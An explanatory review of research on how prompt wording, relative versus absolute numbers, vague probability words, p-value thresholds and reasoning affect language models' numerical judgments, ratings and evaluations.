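A model can also calculate correctly and still report the wrong conclusion. *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) studied this with 300 arithmetic problems about how much two people spend, travel or do. The model has to say whether Person B's total is more than, less than or equal to Person A's. Nearly half of the problems use expressions such as "twice as much", so the model must convert a relative amount into an absolute one.

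Each problem came in 14 versions. Two were neutral, and the others included the word "more", "less" or "equal", either in a question ("Did Person A spend more...?") or in a hint ("Person A often spends more..."), at the beginning or end of the prompt. Shafiei and colleagues gave them to a large and a small model from each of three families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5, and two sizes of Qwen2.5. For each possible answer, they calculated

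error rate toward "more" = wrong answers of "more" / problems where "more" is wrong

and likewise for "less" and "equal". The rate shows the direction of a model's mistakes as well as their number.

In most models, a word was more common among the wrong answers when the prompt contained it. The effect was clearest for "equal", which models seldom chose wrongly after a neutral prompt. When the prompt contained "equal", the rate of wrong "equal" answers reached 94% in one case. Other high error rates had little to do with wording. The smallest Qwen model wrongly answered "more" 93% of the time even after a neutral prompt, which suggests that it gave that answer to almost everything.

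Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't follow the pattern. With the extra sentence at the beginning, its error rate toward "more" was 26% for the neutral prompt, 28% after a hint that Person A often spends *more*, and 51% after a hint that Person A often spends *less*. Shafiei and colleagues suggest that some descriptions of people push the model toward "more" regardless of the hint. A simpler possible explanation is that Sonnet may have used the meaning of the hint instead of copying its last word. The answer describes Person B, who presumably spends more if Person A usually spends less. The hint is irrelevant once the prompt gives the amounts, but it is extra information, so these versions aren't pure tests of framing.

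Mentioning a person's race also had mixed effects. Changing Person B to "an Asian person" raised Sonnet's error rate toward "more" from 28% to 54% after the hint about spending more, but lowered it from 26% to 19% after the neutral prompt.

When the models wrote out their reasoning freely, most error rates fell below 30%. They made more errors when they had to put their reasoning and answer into a fixed format. Shafiei and colleagues read these responses and found that the models had often solved the problem correctly. For example, if Person B spent more and the prompt contained the word "less", a model might conclude that Person A spent less than Person B. This true conclusion was counted as an error because the expected answer was "more".

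A high error rate on this benchmark is therefore evidence that a model's final label can disagree with the calculation before it, and only weak evidence that the model can't compare two quantities. Software that reads only the label gets a wrong answer either way. In the statin experiment, a model might likewise calculate that a drug helps 2 patients in 1,000 and then call the benefit "large" because the prompt said "20%".

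### How rare is "rare"?

Many claims about risk contain no number. "A rare side effect" leaves out both the numerator and the denominator, so a model has to supply a probability or ask for one. For side effects of medicines, European Commission guidance defines "rare" as 0.01% to 0.1% of patients and "common" as 1% to 10%. People tend to assume much higher rates. According to earlier research, they take "rare" to mean 10% on average and "common" to mean 59%.

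Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four chatbots what ten such words meant, in questions written as if by patients. The table shows the average answers to calm questions about mild conditions when the chatbots had to give a number.

| | Rare | Uncommon | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| European guidance | 0.01–0.1% | 0.1–1% | 1–10% |
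| People | 10% | 18% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 4.9% | 10.6% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 6.0% | 12.0% | 65.5% |
| Grok 2.0 | 1.6% | 9.5% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.2% | 15.0% | 16.5% |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were closer to ordinary usage than to the guidance, but this depends on the word and the model. For "common", Grok and Claude were closer to the guidance's upper limit of 10% than to people's 59%. For "rare", all four chatbots gave answers between the guidance's upper limit and people's estimate, but even the lowest was 16 times the limit. A patient who asked ChatGPT-4o about a rare side effect could believe that it affects 49 people in 1,000, when "rare" in the leaflet means at most one.

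The number also changed significantly in 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word when the patient sounded anxious or asked about a severe condition. A severe condition could give a model some reason to read "common" differently, but the patient's anxiety doesn't change how many people have the side effect.

Newer models can be much more reliable at the reverse task, turning numbers into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models a list of 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood or a case of cancer. Each model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was. GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same list. Its likelihood phrases were also close to the ranges experts assign to them, with an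 average error of 8 percentage points, compared with 24 to 41 points for other models. Most of those models were small, so the comparison is little evidence about other leading systems.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 for certainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and no model scored above 0.40. The score measures whether a model's phrases follow the correct order, and it falls when a model leaves some of them unused. Giving the models the relevant statistics didn't help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble choosing the words rather than doing the calculation.

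The low scores may be partly due to the test material. Even in the least certain lists, the standard deviation of the estimates was at most about 7 percentage points. Few people would call such a prediction "completely uncertain", so a model had good reason to avoid the phrase. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues instead scored certainty by how widely the estimates varied, GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57.

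Choosing a phrase to describe a known number is easier than giving a number for a vague word, and sometimes a model should do neither. When Jackson and colleagues let the chatbots answer freely, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini gave no number in about 93% of replies, Grok in 76% and Claude in 31%. Refusals were more common when the patient was anxious or the condition severe. A refusal informs the patient only if the chatbot also asks which medicine it is or says where to find the actual frequency, and the refusal rates don't show how often that happened.

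## Do reasoning, size and training remove the effects?

Reasoning makes models more consistent when arithmetic can settle the question, such as a choice between two gambles with different average payoffs, but it hasn't removed framing effects from ratings or advice. Among models from 2022 to 2024, larger and newer ones answered more probability questions correctly, but their answers to preference questions were often more like people's.

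### Twenty models and three pairs of gambles

The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from Ge and colleagues, who gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same choices between money gambles. Seven of the models were commercial ones available in 2025: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek Chat and DeepSeek R1. The other 13 were downloadable Qwen and Olmo models from 2024 and 2025, including six snapshots from partway through training.

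The study used only three pairs of gambles. One is a choice between an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and a sure gain of $3,500, and its loss version replaces the gains with equal losses. The three commercial reasoning models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, mostly followed the rule of choosing the option with the better average payoff. Their choices correlated with that rule at 0.86 to 1, compared with less than 0.5 for the commercial conversational models and 0.14 for people. The human figure is low partly because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the rule.

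Ge and colleagues also conclude that gain and loss framing hardly affects reasoning models, and that it affects conversational models more than people. They measure this with

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

where p is the share of runs that chose a given option. The gamble above is worth $4,000 on average, so someone who follows the average takes it when there is money to win and refuses it when there is money to lose. The formula therefore expects the choice to reverse. Here is what it gives for four imaginary choosers:

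| Chooser | Gambles to win $5,000 | Gambles when $5,000 could be lost | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the average payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Takes sure gains but gambles on losses | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure option | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The second chooser behaves as most people do in the disease problem and still gets a perfect score, while the fourth consistently dislikes risk and gets the lowest possible score. A group whose members disagree can also look like the coin tosser, and the participants' combined choices about losses were close to random. The score is therefore poor evidence that people are less prone to framing than conversational models.

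The correlation with the average payoff is more informative because it shows which option the reasoning models preferred. But average payoff can't determine the choice in the disease problem, where both programs save 200 people on average.

### Is it the training or the thinking?

Ge and colleagues attribute the split to training in mathematical reasoning. Commercial models differ in too many ways to test this, so they compared downloadable models that come in a conversational and a reasoning version. They fitted each model's choices with

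P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [value of A − value of B]))

The value of each option depends on the model's estimated attitude to risk, and β measures how closely the model's choices follow these values. When β is near 0, the model chooses almost at random. When β is 1,000, the maximum allowed in the fit, the model nearly always chooses the option with the higher value.

| Model | Version | β when winning | β when losing |
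|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Conversational | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematical | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3 30B | Conversational | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 30B | Reasoning | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Conversational | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The two conversational Qwen models, unlike their counterparts, chose almost at random when they could lose money. The values are approximate, especially where they hit the limit, but all three pairs differ in the same direction.

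The Olmo pair complicates the explanation. Its developers made the conversational version by further training an early snapshot of the reasoning version. That snapshot already had a β of 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses. After the first stage of conversational training, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, β was 309 for gains and 130 for losses. Later stages of training changed little in either version. The conversational model had therefore been trained to reason too, so it may matter more whether a model still works through a problem before it answers.

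Asking a model to explain its choice isn't a reliable substitute for having it reason before choosing. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the average-payoff rule, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them away again. The prompt asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so a conversational model could write its choice first and justify it afterwards.

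### Switching reasoning on and off

A cleaner way to test the effect of thinking is to switch it on and off in the same model. Kraishan (2026) did this with GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*. He also compared DeepSeek R1 with the conversational DeepSeek V3, and the reasoning and conversational versions of Qwen3 with each other. The test used 30 questions from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases, including framing. Each question had a control version and a version meant to trigger the bias, and most models answered each version ten times per setting.

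Kraishan measured the distance between a model's average answers to the two versions, as a share of the answer scale. In all four families, this distance was slightly larger with reasoning. For GPT-5.1, it rose from 0.243 to 0.299. The average increase across families was 0.031, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074. Reasoning may therefore have made no difference, but if it reduced the distance on average, the reduction was probably no more than 0.010.

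The models didn't reason for very long. Kraishan limited reasoning to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, the pieces of text a model writes in. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens on average under all three limits, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used between 437 and 620. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 used more, but the limits had little effect on them either. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias within these ranges, but the results don't show what several thousand tokens of reasoning would do.

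Counting every shift as bias is also a problem. Kraishan notes that someone who follows the average payoff would produce the shift he observed on the five questions about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. If that person should answer the two versions of a question differently, the versions aren't equivalent and the shift may be correct. These questions account for roughly a third or more of the average distance. A reasoning model that follows average payoffs more closely, as in Ge and colleagues' study, could therefore look more biased.

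In the framing tests, all seven models shifted in the opposite direction from people, by an average of 34% of the scale. That is about two points on the seven-point scale used by Malberg and colleagues, who found shifts of roughly the same size in the human direction with questions from the same benchmark. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have pushed newer models past neutrality.

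A simpler possibility is an error in the sign of the score, which would produce an effect of similar size in the opposite direction. Kraishan has published the scored data, so researchers can check this. The comparison between reasoning and conversational models would still hold, because it uses only the size of each shift.

It also compares models across six biases, and five questions are too few to rule out a moderate improvement on framing alone. Kraishan cites a 2025 study by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, resisted framing better than other models but had no comparable advantage on other biases.

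### Consistent because it never changes its mind

A model can pass a framing test by giving the same answer every time. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* compared reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google with 2,507 physicians on ten scenarios. According to a machine-generated summary, one model avoided six of the ten biases but gave inflexible answers. Other biases, such as hindsight bias, persisted across the models, and their answers differed significantly from the physicians' in every scenario.

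The summary gives no separate result for framing, so this is weak evidence about framing effects. But inflexible answers can hide those effects in tests. If a model recommends surgery in every run, its framing gap is zero, even if the wording changes how strongly it leans toward surgery. TypeSafe's Jev showed such a shift in the disease problem. If a model always gives the same recommendation in a case that physicians disagree about, the patient may also not learn that the decision is close.

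Another medical study, *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases*, compared Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B with their reasoning versions on 1,273 clinical cases, using a dataset that covers seven biases. If the conclusion in its title is right, reasoning doesn't always protect a model from bias, even when a question has a correct answer. Diagnosing a patient differs from comparing two averages, though, because the case description doesn't supply a formula.

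### Does reasoning help only when there is something to calculate?

Both the gambling study and Zhang and colleagues' advice study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its choices in the gambles mostly followed the average payoff, but its advice changed between gain and loss wording in about a third of matched sets, as did GPT-5's. One explanation is that reasoning helps more when a calculation determines the answer than when the model has to form a preference.

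The two tasks fit this explanation. The gambles state every payoff and probability, while the advice scenarios give a probability but can leave out how much the person stands to gain or lose, as in the $8,000 startup example. The model then can't calculate where "uncertain" should end and "no" should begin, so the wording has more room to influence its answer.

The money illusion study by Ciganovic and colleagues provides similar evidence within one set of models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. These models compared raises almost perfectly but chose different contracts when the wording changed, though the contract versions also gave different information.

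Reasoning models still fail at some calculations, so the explanation is incomplete. OpenAI's o3-mini got the cat puzzle wrong although the prompt supplied every number. Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds in their gambles with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, from which a model could estimate the averages. The commercial reasoning models then followed the average-payoff rule somewhat less closely, and most of the downloadable ones followed it much less closely. Reasoning seems to help most when the prompt supplies the numbers and makes it obvious how to use them.

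These studies also differ in their answer formats and measures, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Changing the gamble's chance of success in the disease problem could provide a better test. At the original one-third chance, the two programs both save 200 people on average. The gamble would save an average of 300 people at one-half and 120 at one-fifth.

A tester could give all three versions, in gain and loss wording, to the same model with reasoning on and off. If reasoning works by calculating averages, it should shrink the framing gap at one-half and one-fifth but leave most of it at one-third, where the two options have equal averages. If the gap also disappeared at one-third, reasoning would be making the answers consistent in some other way, perhaps by identifying the two descriptions as equivalent.

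The newest models in the comparisons by Ge and colleagues and by Kraishan are GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from late 2025. Jhang's study includes the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it is about base rates, so it can't show whether they are more consistent when a question calls for a preference.

### Larger models, better beliefs and more human preferences

A similar divide between calculation and preference appears in models without a separate reasoning step. Bini and colleagues tested 12 models: one from 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo), three from 2023 (GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B) and eight from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Haiku, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, and Llama 3 in two sizes). Each model answered 16 questions, usually 100 times per question.

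Ten of the questions are about beliefs, such as how probable something is, and have a right answer. The other six are about preferences, and the researchers count an answer as rational if it fits expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. Compared with older models from the same companies, the large newer models gave rational answers 41 percentage points more often on belief questions and 23 points less often on preference questions. Compared with smaller models of the same generation, their rate of rational answers was 24 points higher on belief questions and 33 points lower on preference questions.

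The table shows results for the four large models. Each middle column counts the questions on which most of a model's answers were of the kind named in the column's heading.

| Model | Human-like on preferences, of 6 | Rational on beliefs, of 10 | Human-like on the $1,000 and $2,000 question | Correct on the base-rate question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 | 100% | 0% |
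| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 | 0% | 100% |

The $1,000 and $2,000 question is Kahneman and Tversky's pair of choices with the same final sums. Three of the four models took the sure gain and gambled on the loss in every run, as most people do. Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both choices. The models could have noticed that the sums matched, because both choices were in the same prompt, but they were instructed to treat the two scenarios as completely separate.

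The good results on the base-rate question don't establish that the models have stopped neglecting base rates. The question comes from a 1973 paper by Kahneman and Tversky and appears to be a version of the lawyers-and-engineers problem, on which Li and Rui based their test about Jason. Yet Li and Rui found that these same four models nearly ignored the base rate when the description fitted a stereotype, so a model can evidently pass one version of the problem and fail another.

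The comparison by size is also imperfect. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but GPT-4o is newer and scored higher on a standard test of knowledge, so differences in training could explain some of the apparent effect of size.

### Human text, feedback or memory?

Models learn from text written by people, so they could pick up human preferences along with human language. This would explain why larger models, which can reproduce more of the patterns in that text, choose more like people. It doesn't by itself explain why they also become more accurate about probabilities. In the gambling study, Ge and colleagues found that larger downloadable models were generally closer to both people's choices and the average-payoff rule.

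People and models can make similar choices through different processes, as Rodman and Zwaan point out in a 2026 editorial that *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarizes. They argue that emotion and context can contribute to human bias, while a model's bias reflects statistical associations. A person may gamble because a sure loss feels worse, while a model may simply have learned that descriptions of sure losses often precede a decision to gamble.

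Bini and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback causes human-like preferences. In this stage of training, people judge a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. But according to the paper's list, all twelve models had this training, including the older ones, so it can explain the trend only if newer models received more feedback or responded to it more strongly. The Olmo snapshots also offer little support for this explanation, since a stage of training on preferred answers hardly changed how those models gambled.

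Other experiments suggest that further training, after a model's initial training on text, can introduce biases or weaken them. Kraishan cites Itzhak and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, can introduce biases that the original model didn't have. He also cites Hagendorff and colleagues, who found that some intuitive errors of earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. Instruction tuning can use many kinds of examples, so there is no reason to expect it to affect every bias the same way.

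Memorization could explain both trends in Bini and colleagues' results, because their questions come from well-known research. Textbooks usually give the right answer when they discuss a belief question, but they report what most people chose when they discuss a preference question. A larger model that remembers more of these discussions would therefore answer belief questions more accurately and preference questions more like a human, without any change in how it reasons.

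One of their experiments used new data, so a model couldn't have memorized the answers. It showed models a chart of 40 numbers from a series in which

next value = constant + ρ × current value + random noise

and asked them to predict the next two. People tend to forecast as if ρ, the persistence of the series, were higher than it is. The smaller models did the same, but the one-step forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied values close to the true ones. Their advantage on beliefs therefore isn't all memory. It was also fragile, because the larger models overestimated ρ when they forecast five steps ahead, and describing the equation to them made their one-step forecasts worse.

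Reasoning may reduce the dependence on memory. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports that Bedi and colleagues edited medical multiple-choice questions so that the right option became "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell by 26.5 to 38.2 percentage points in Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but by 8.8 points in DeepSeek R1 and 16.2 in o3-mini, which are reasoning models. The edit also makes the questions harder, because a model must reject every specific answer, so the drops don't measure memorization alone.

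But Zhang and colleagues found framing effects with newly written advice scenarios, so memorized problems can't explain every framing effect. Even without remembering a particular problem, a model could have learned that people discourage a plan more often when it's described by its chance of failure.

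## Can a model be trusted to evaluate numerical claims?

Models are fairly reliable at the arithmetic behind a numerical claim when they have every figure, but their ratings of how serious or beneficial something is still depend on the wording. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, gave four models different headlines about the same events. Emotional wording with an approximate number raised the models' severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points on a five-point scale.

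Such ratings matter in practice because models now classify, rank and moderate news before most readers see it. Researchers are also training models specifically to check figures. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes a shared research challenge with a task on numerical claims, and notes that these are harder for models to verify than claims without numbers.

### Sixty events, five headlines each

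Zhou and Zhang wrote five headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events: an objective one, one with a negative verb, one that combined emotional wording with an approximate number, a positive one, and a restatement in the passive voice. Four Chinese models rated how misleading each headline was and, separately, how severe the event was. They gave each rating five times.

The table shows how far the average ratings moved from those for the objective headline. The last column shows how much of the severity shift disappeared when the model also received the article.

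| Model | Misleadingness, negative verb | Severity, emotional wording and approximate number | Severity, positive wording | Severity shift removed by the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +1.06 | +0.65 | −0.47 | 75% |
| Dots3-note-preview | +0.85 | +0.88 | −0.52 | 80% |
| MiMo-v2.5-pro | +0.70 | +0.76 | −0.47 | 54% |
| LongCat-2.0 | +0.33 | +0.71 | −0.34 | 64% |

Depending on the model, the gap between the emotional and the positive headline about the same event was therefore 1.05 to 1.40 points, which is large on a scale from 1 to 5.

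The effect was smaller with real news headlines. Zhou and Zhang found 29 pairs of these, one objective and one manipulative, and the manipulative one raised severity ratings by 0.19 to 0.54 points. But manipulative headlines aren't rare. Among 63,926 headlines from three Chinese outlets, 20.7% used a number for shock value, and a quarter of those about health fell into the two most intense of five framing levels.

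A model given only a headline has some reason to react to its tone, because editors presumably use dramatic words more often for serious events. An article can supply exact figures and context, leaving less to infer from the tone, which may be why adding it removed more than half of the shift in every model. If these reductions apply to the emotional headlines, a shift of 0.16 to 0.35 points remained with the article, when the models had much less reason to react to tone.

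The experiment can't show how much of the shift came from the number, because the emotional headlines changed the adjectives and the figure together. "Nearly 1,000" also doesn't mean quite the same as 962, so the experiment isn't a clean test of framing. It doesn't test denominator neglect.

The published shifts also have no confidence intervals, and the analysis doesn't account for the correlation between ratings of the same event. Thousands of ratings of 60 events are much weaker evidence than the same number of ratings of different events. All four models shifted in the same direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the exact sizes of the shifts are uncertain. The headlines were also all in Chinese.

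### Noticing a frame without resisting it

All four models rated both the emotional and the positive headlines as more misleading than the objective ones. They also rated events as more severe when the headline was emotional and less severe when it was positive. The wording therefore shifted their severity ratings even though they rated it as more misleading.

Noticing a frame and resisting it are therefore separate abilities. A company that tests whether its model can spot slanted headlines learns little about whether slant affects the model's other ratings. The models gave the two ratings separately, so nothing in the severity question prompted them to check the headline for slant.

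*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same split with a stronger design. It used 30 cancer-trial abstracts that made the treatment sound beneficial even though the trial's main result was not statistically significant, a practice known as spin. Researchers had earlier rewritten each abstract without the spin. In one, they changed the conclusion that treatment A was "at least as effective as" its comparator to say that it was "not more effective".

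The 22 models correctly judged whether an abstract contained spin 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 97% of the time. But when Yun and colleagues asked for a rating from 0 to 10 of how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, the models' ratings averaged 3.38 points higher for abstracts with spin. The difference was 0.71 points for clinicians and researchers in an earlier study. Even models that detected spin more than 80% of the time had a larger difference in ratings than the experts did.

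Some of that shift may be justified, because the rewritten abstracts sometimes contained different facts. The one about treatment A added the death rates and another result that showed no benefit. These models also date from 2024 or earlier. In a second set of 150 abstracts from other medical fields, GPT-4o, rather than human experts, removed the spin. The average shift there was 1.99 points.

Similarly, the experts rated the trials with spin as less rigorous than the same trials without it, but still thought the treatments were more beneficial.

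### The same trials, asked about in two ways

The person asking can also introduce a frame. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (April 2026) gave eight models abstracts of clinical trials and a patient's question, worded either positively (e.g. "How effective is X for Y?") or negatively (e.g. "How ineffective is X for Y?"). Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each answer as describing the outcome under treatment as higher, lower, the same or uncertain.

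Answers to opposite questions agreed less often than two answers to the same positive question. Agreement fell from 75.4% to 72.4% for single questions and from 78.4% to 70.7% in four-turn conversations.

These effects are small but would be hard for a patient to notice. Answers to opposite questions had almost as many cited trials in common as two answers to the same question did. Someone who checked the citations would find real studies on the right subject and no sign that the wording had influenced the conclusion.

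Many of the question pairs weren't equivalent. Hearing that a treatment "worked great" for a friend is different evidence from hearing that it didn't work, even if neither should count for much against a clinical trial. But the effect was largest for "How effective" and "How ineffective", where the patient adds no evidence, so the anecdotes can't explain all of it.

A bigger weakness is that the baseline repeats only the positive questions, so it doesn't show how often two answers to the same negative question agree. If negative questions make answers more variable, agreement would fall even if they didn't consistently push the model toward a worse conclusion.

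Fact-checkers could introduce the same problem by asking "Is this claim exaggerated?", because the question suggests an answer. In the multiple-choice part of the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, nine downloadable models answered 55% to 62% of questions correctly when the wording was neutral. Their accuracy was 70% to 90% when the question named the correct option, but 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one.

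### A p-value of 0.049 or 0.051

A numerical claim often comes with a verdict, such as "statistically significant". Researchers usually apply this label when a result's p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The 0.05 cutoff is arbitrary, and p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are practically the same evidence.

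McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested whether models' answers change abruptly at the threshold. In one scenario, 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B. The model had to say whether a new patient would be more, less or equally likely to recover if given Drug A rather than Drug B, or whether this "cannot be determined". In a separate question, it had to recommend a drug or say that there was no difference.

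With no earlier evidence about either drug, a standard Bayesian calculation gives

P(Drug A is better) = 1 − p/2

The value of 1 − p/2 is 97.55% when p is 0.049 and 97.45% when p is 0.051, so an answer that changes between the two is hard to defend.

In a third, even simpler question, one group of cancer patients lived 8.2 months on average and another lived 7.5, and the model had to choose the best summary of the result. The right answer follows from comparing the two averages, whatever the p-value is. The table shows how many of 100 answers were right as the p-value rose from 0.049 to 0.051. For the two drug questions, the right answer is Drug A.

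| Model | Which group lived longer | Which drug works better for a new patient | Which drug to recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 → 94 | 100 → 31 | 100 → 99 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 99 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| o3-mini | 100 → 94 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 18 |

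A cautious reader could defensibly answer "cannot be determined" at a p-value of 0.051, but would give the same answer at 0.049. At 0.051, GPT-4 Turbo always recommended Drug A but never said that a patient was more likely to recover on it. The recommendation question had no "cannot be determined" option, which probably explains the difference.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have misread the question about survival as one about patients in general. It answered correctly every time when each option began with a phrase limiting it to the people in the study.

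Claude 3 Haiku looks best in the table, although it was the smallest and oldest of the Claude models tested. The right answer was always Option A, so a preference for the first option could have helped it. But it didn't always choose Option A. When the prompt included the American Statistical Association's advice on p-values, which warns against relying on a threshold, its score on the new-patient question at p = 0.051 fell from 100 to 0.

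These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But even o3-mini, a reasoning model, changed its prediction completely between p-values of 0.049 and 0.051. A model used as an evaluator could likewise call "Drug A helped more patients" accurate at 0.049 and unsupported at 0.051.

### The same claim with different instructions

An evaluator's verdict on a claim can also change when only the instructions differ. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had 25 models judge 880 items, each under two equivalent instructions. One instruction began "Is this statement factually correct?" and another "Is the following statement accurate?" Both required a yes or no answer.

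Bellibatlu and colleagues also repeated the instructions unchanged, and counted only the agreement lost beyond that baseline as the effect of rewording. By this measure, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points for judging whether a statement was true, and 18.1 points for rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Most of that difference came from the scale. When they reduced the five ratings to "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points. A five-point scale has more boundaries to cross, and most of the changes were by a single point.

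Models also differed widely in how much rewording affected them. On true-or-false judgments, it lowered the scores of Gemini 3.7 Flash by 1.6 points, Claude Opus 4.7 by 3 points and Magistral Small by 14 points. The wording of instructions may therefore be a small concern for a site that asks a good model yes-or-no questions, and a larger one for a site that asks for ratings.

The study included no OpenAI models, and its true-or-false statements were general knowledge, not statistics. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions were equivalent. If "accurate" sets a slightly different standard from "factually correct", some of the changed verdicts were reasonable.

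### Random error and a push in one direction

Some of an evaluator's inconsistency is random, and random errors tend to cancel out. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two other models' answers to 500 mathematics and coding questions three times. The overall score moved by about one point on a scale of 100, but 21.2% of the individual verdicts changed between runs. Between the first two runs, 56 verdicts moved toward one model and 49 toward the other, so the changes nearly canceled out.

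That is good enough for deciding which of two models is better overall, but not for deciding whether a particular claim deserves a warning label, because the claim's author gets one verdict, not the average of 500.

Repeating the judgment helps with this problem. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran each of 29 comparisons 50 times with two small OpenAI models. A single verdict matched the majority of the 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% took a vote of 11 runs. The answers were closely matched in quality, so clearer cases should need fewer runs. But a majority of 50 can be wrong if something pushes most of the runs in the same direction.

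An invented example shows what such a push can do. Suppose a website asks a model to rate from 1 to 5 how serious a risk each health claim describes, and flags every claim that scores 3.5 or more for review by an editor. Two articles report the same true finding about a snack:

- Eating it daily raises the ten-year risk of a disease *by 25%*, from 4 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000.
- Eating it daily raises the ten-year risk of a disease *by 0.1 percentage points*, from 4 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000.

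Both sentences give the starting risk and the final risk, so they should get the same score. Suppose instead that the model gives the relative version 3.8 on average and the absolute version 3.2, and that single ratings vary around those averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the website averages n ratings of each version, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 / √n, but the 0.6-point gap between the versions remains.

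| Ratings averaged | Chance that the relative version gets a flag | Chance that the absolute version gets a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | 88% | 12% |
| 9 | 96% | 4% |

Luck plays a large part in which article gets a flag when each is rated once, but the wording decides almost every time when nine ratings are averaged. Averaging would make the website's results look more consistent, since each article would nearly always get the same verdict if it were evaluated again, but the two articles would get different verdicts more often than before.

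The 0.6-point gap is an assumption, because nobody appears to have measured it for relative and absolute risks. It is slightly smaller than the shifts Zhou and Zhang found for emotional headlines. It would change the outcome only for claims near the threshold, which would be 15% of claims (0.6 / 4) if ratings were spread evenly between 1 and 5.

A higher score for the relative version could be correct if the website asks how *misleading* each sentence is, since "25%" makes a small increase sound large, but not if it asks how large the risk is, because the risk is identical in both sentences.

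Averaging over several models instead of several runs helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) put the figure at about 3.5 votes for a panel of ten. In the headline experiment, all four models rated emotional headlines as describing more severe events, so averaging their ratings would still have left a shift of 0.75 points.

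### Why use a model anyway?

The alternative to a model is usually a person, and people make the same errors. Zhou and Zhang asked 20 people to rate headlines about the real events in their study. A negative verb raised the people's misleadingness ratings by 0.76 points, within the models' range of 0.33 to 1.06. The sample is too small to show that people and models are equally sensitive, but it gives no reason to think human raters would have been unaffected.

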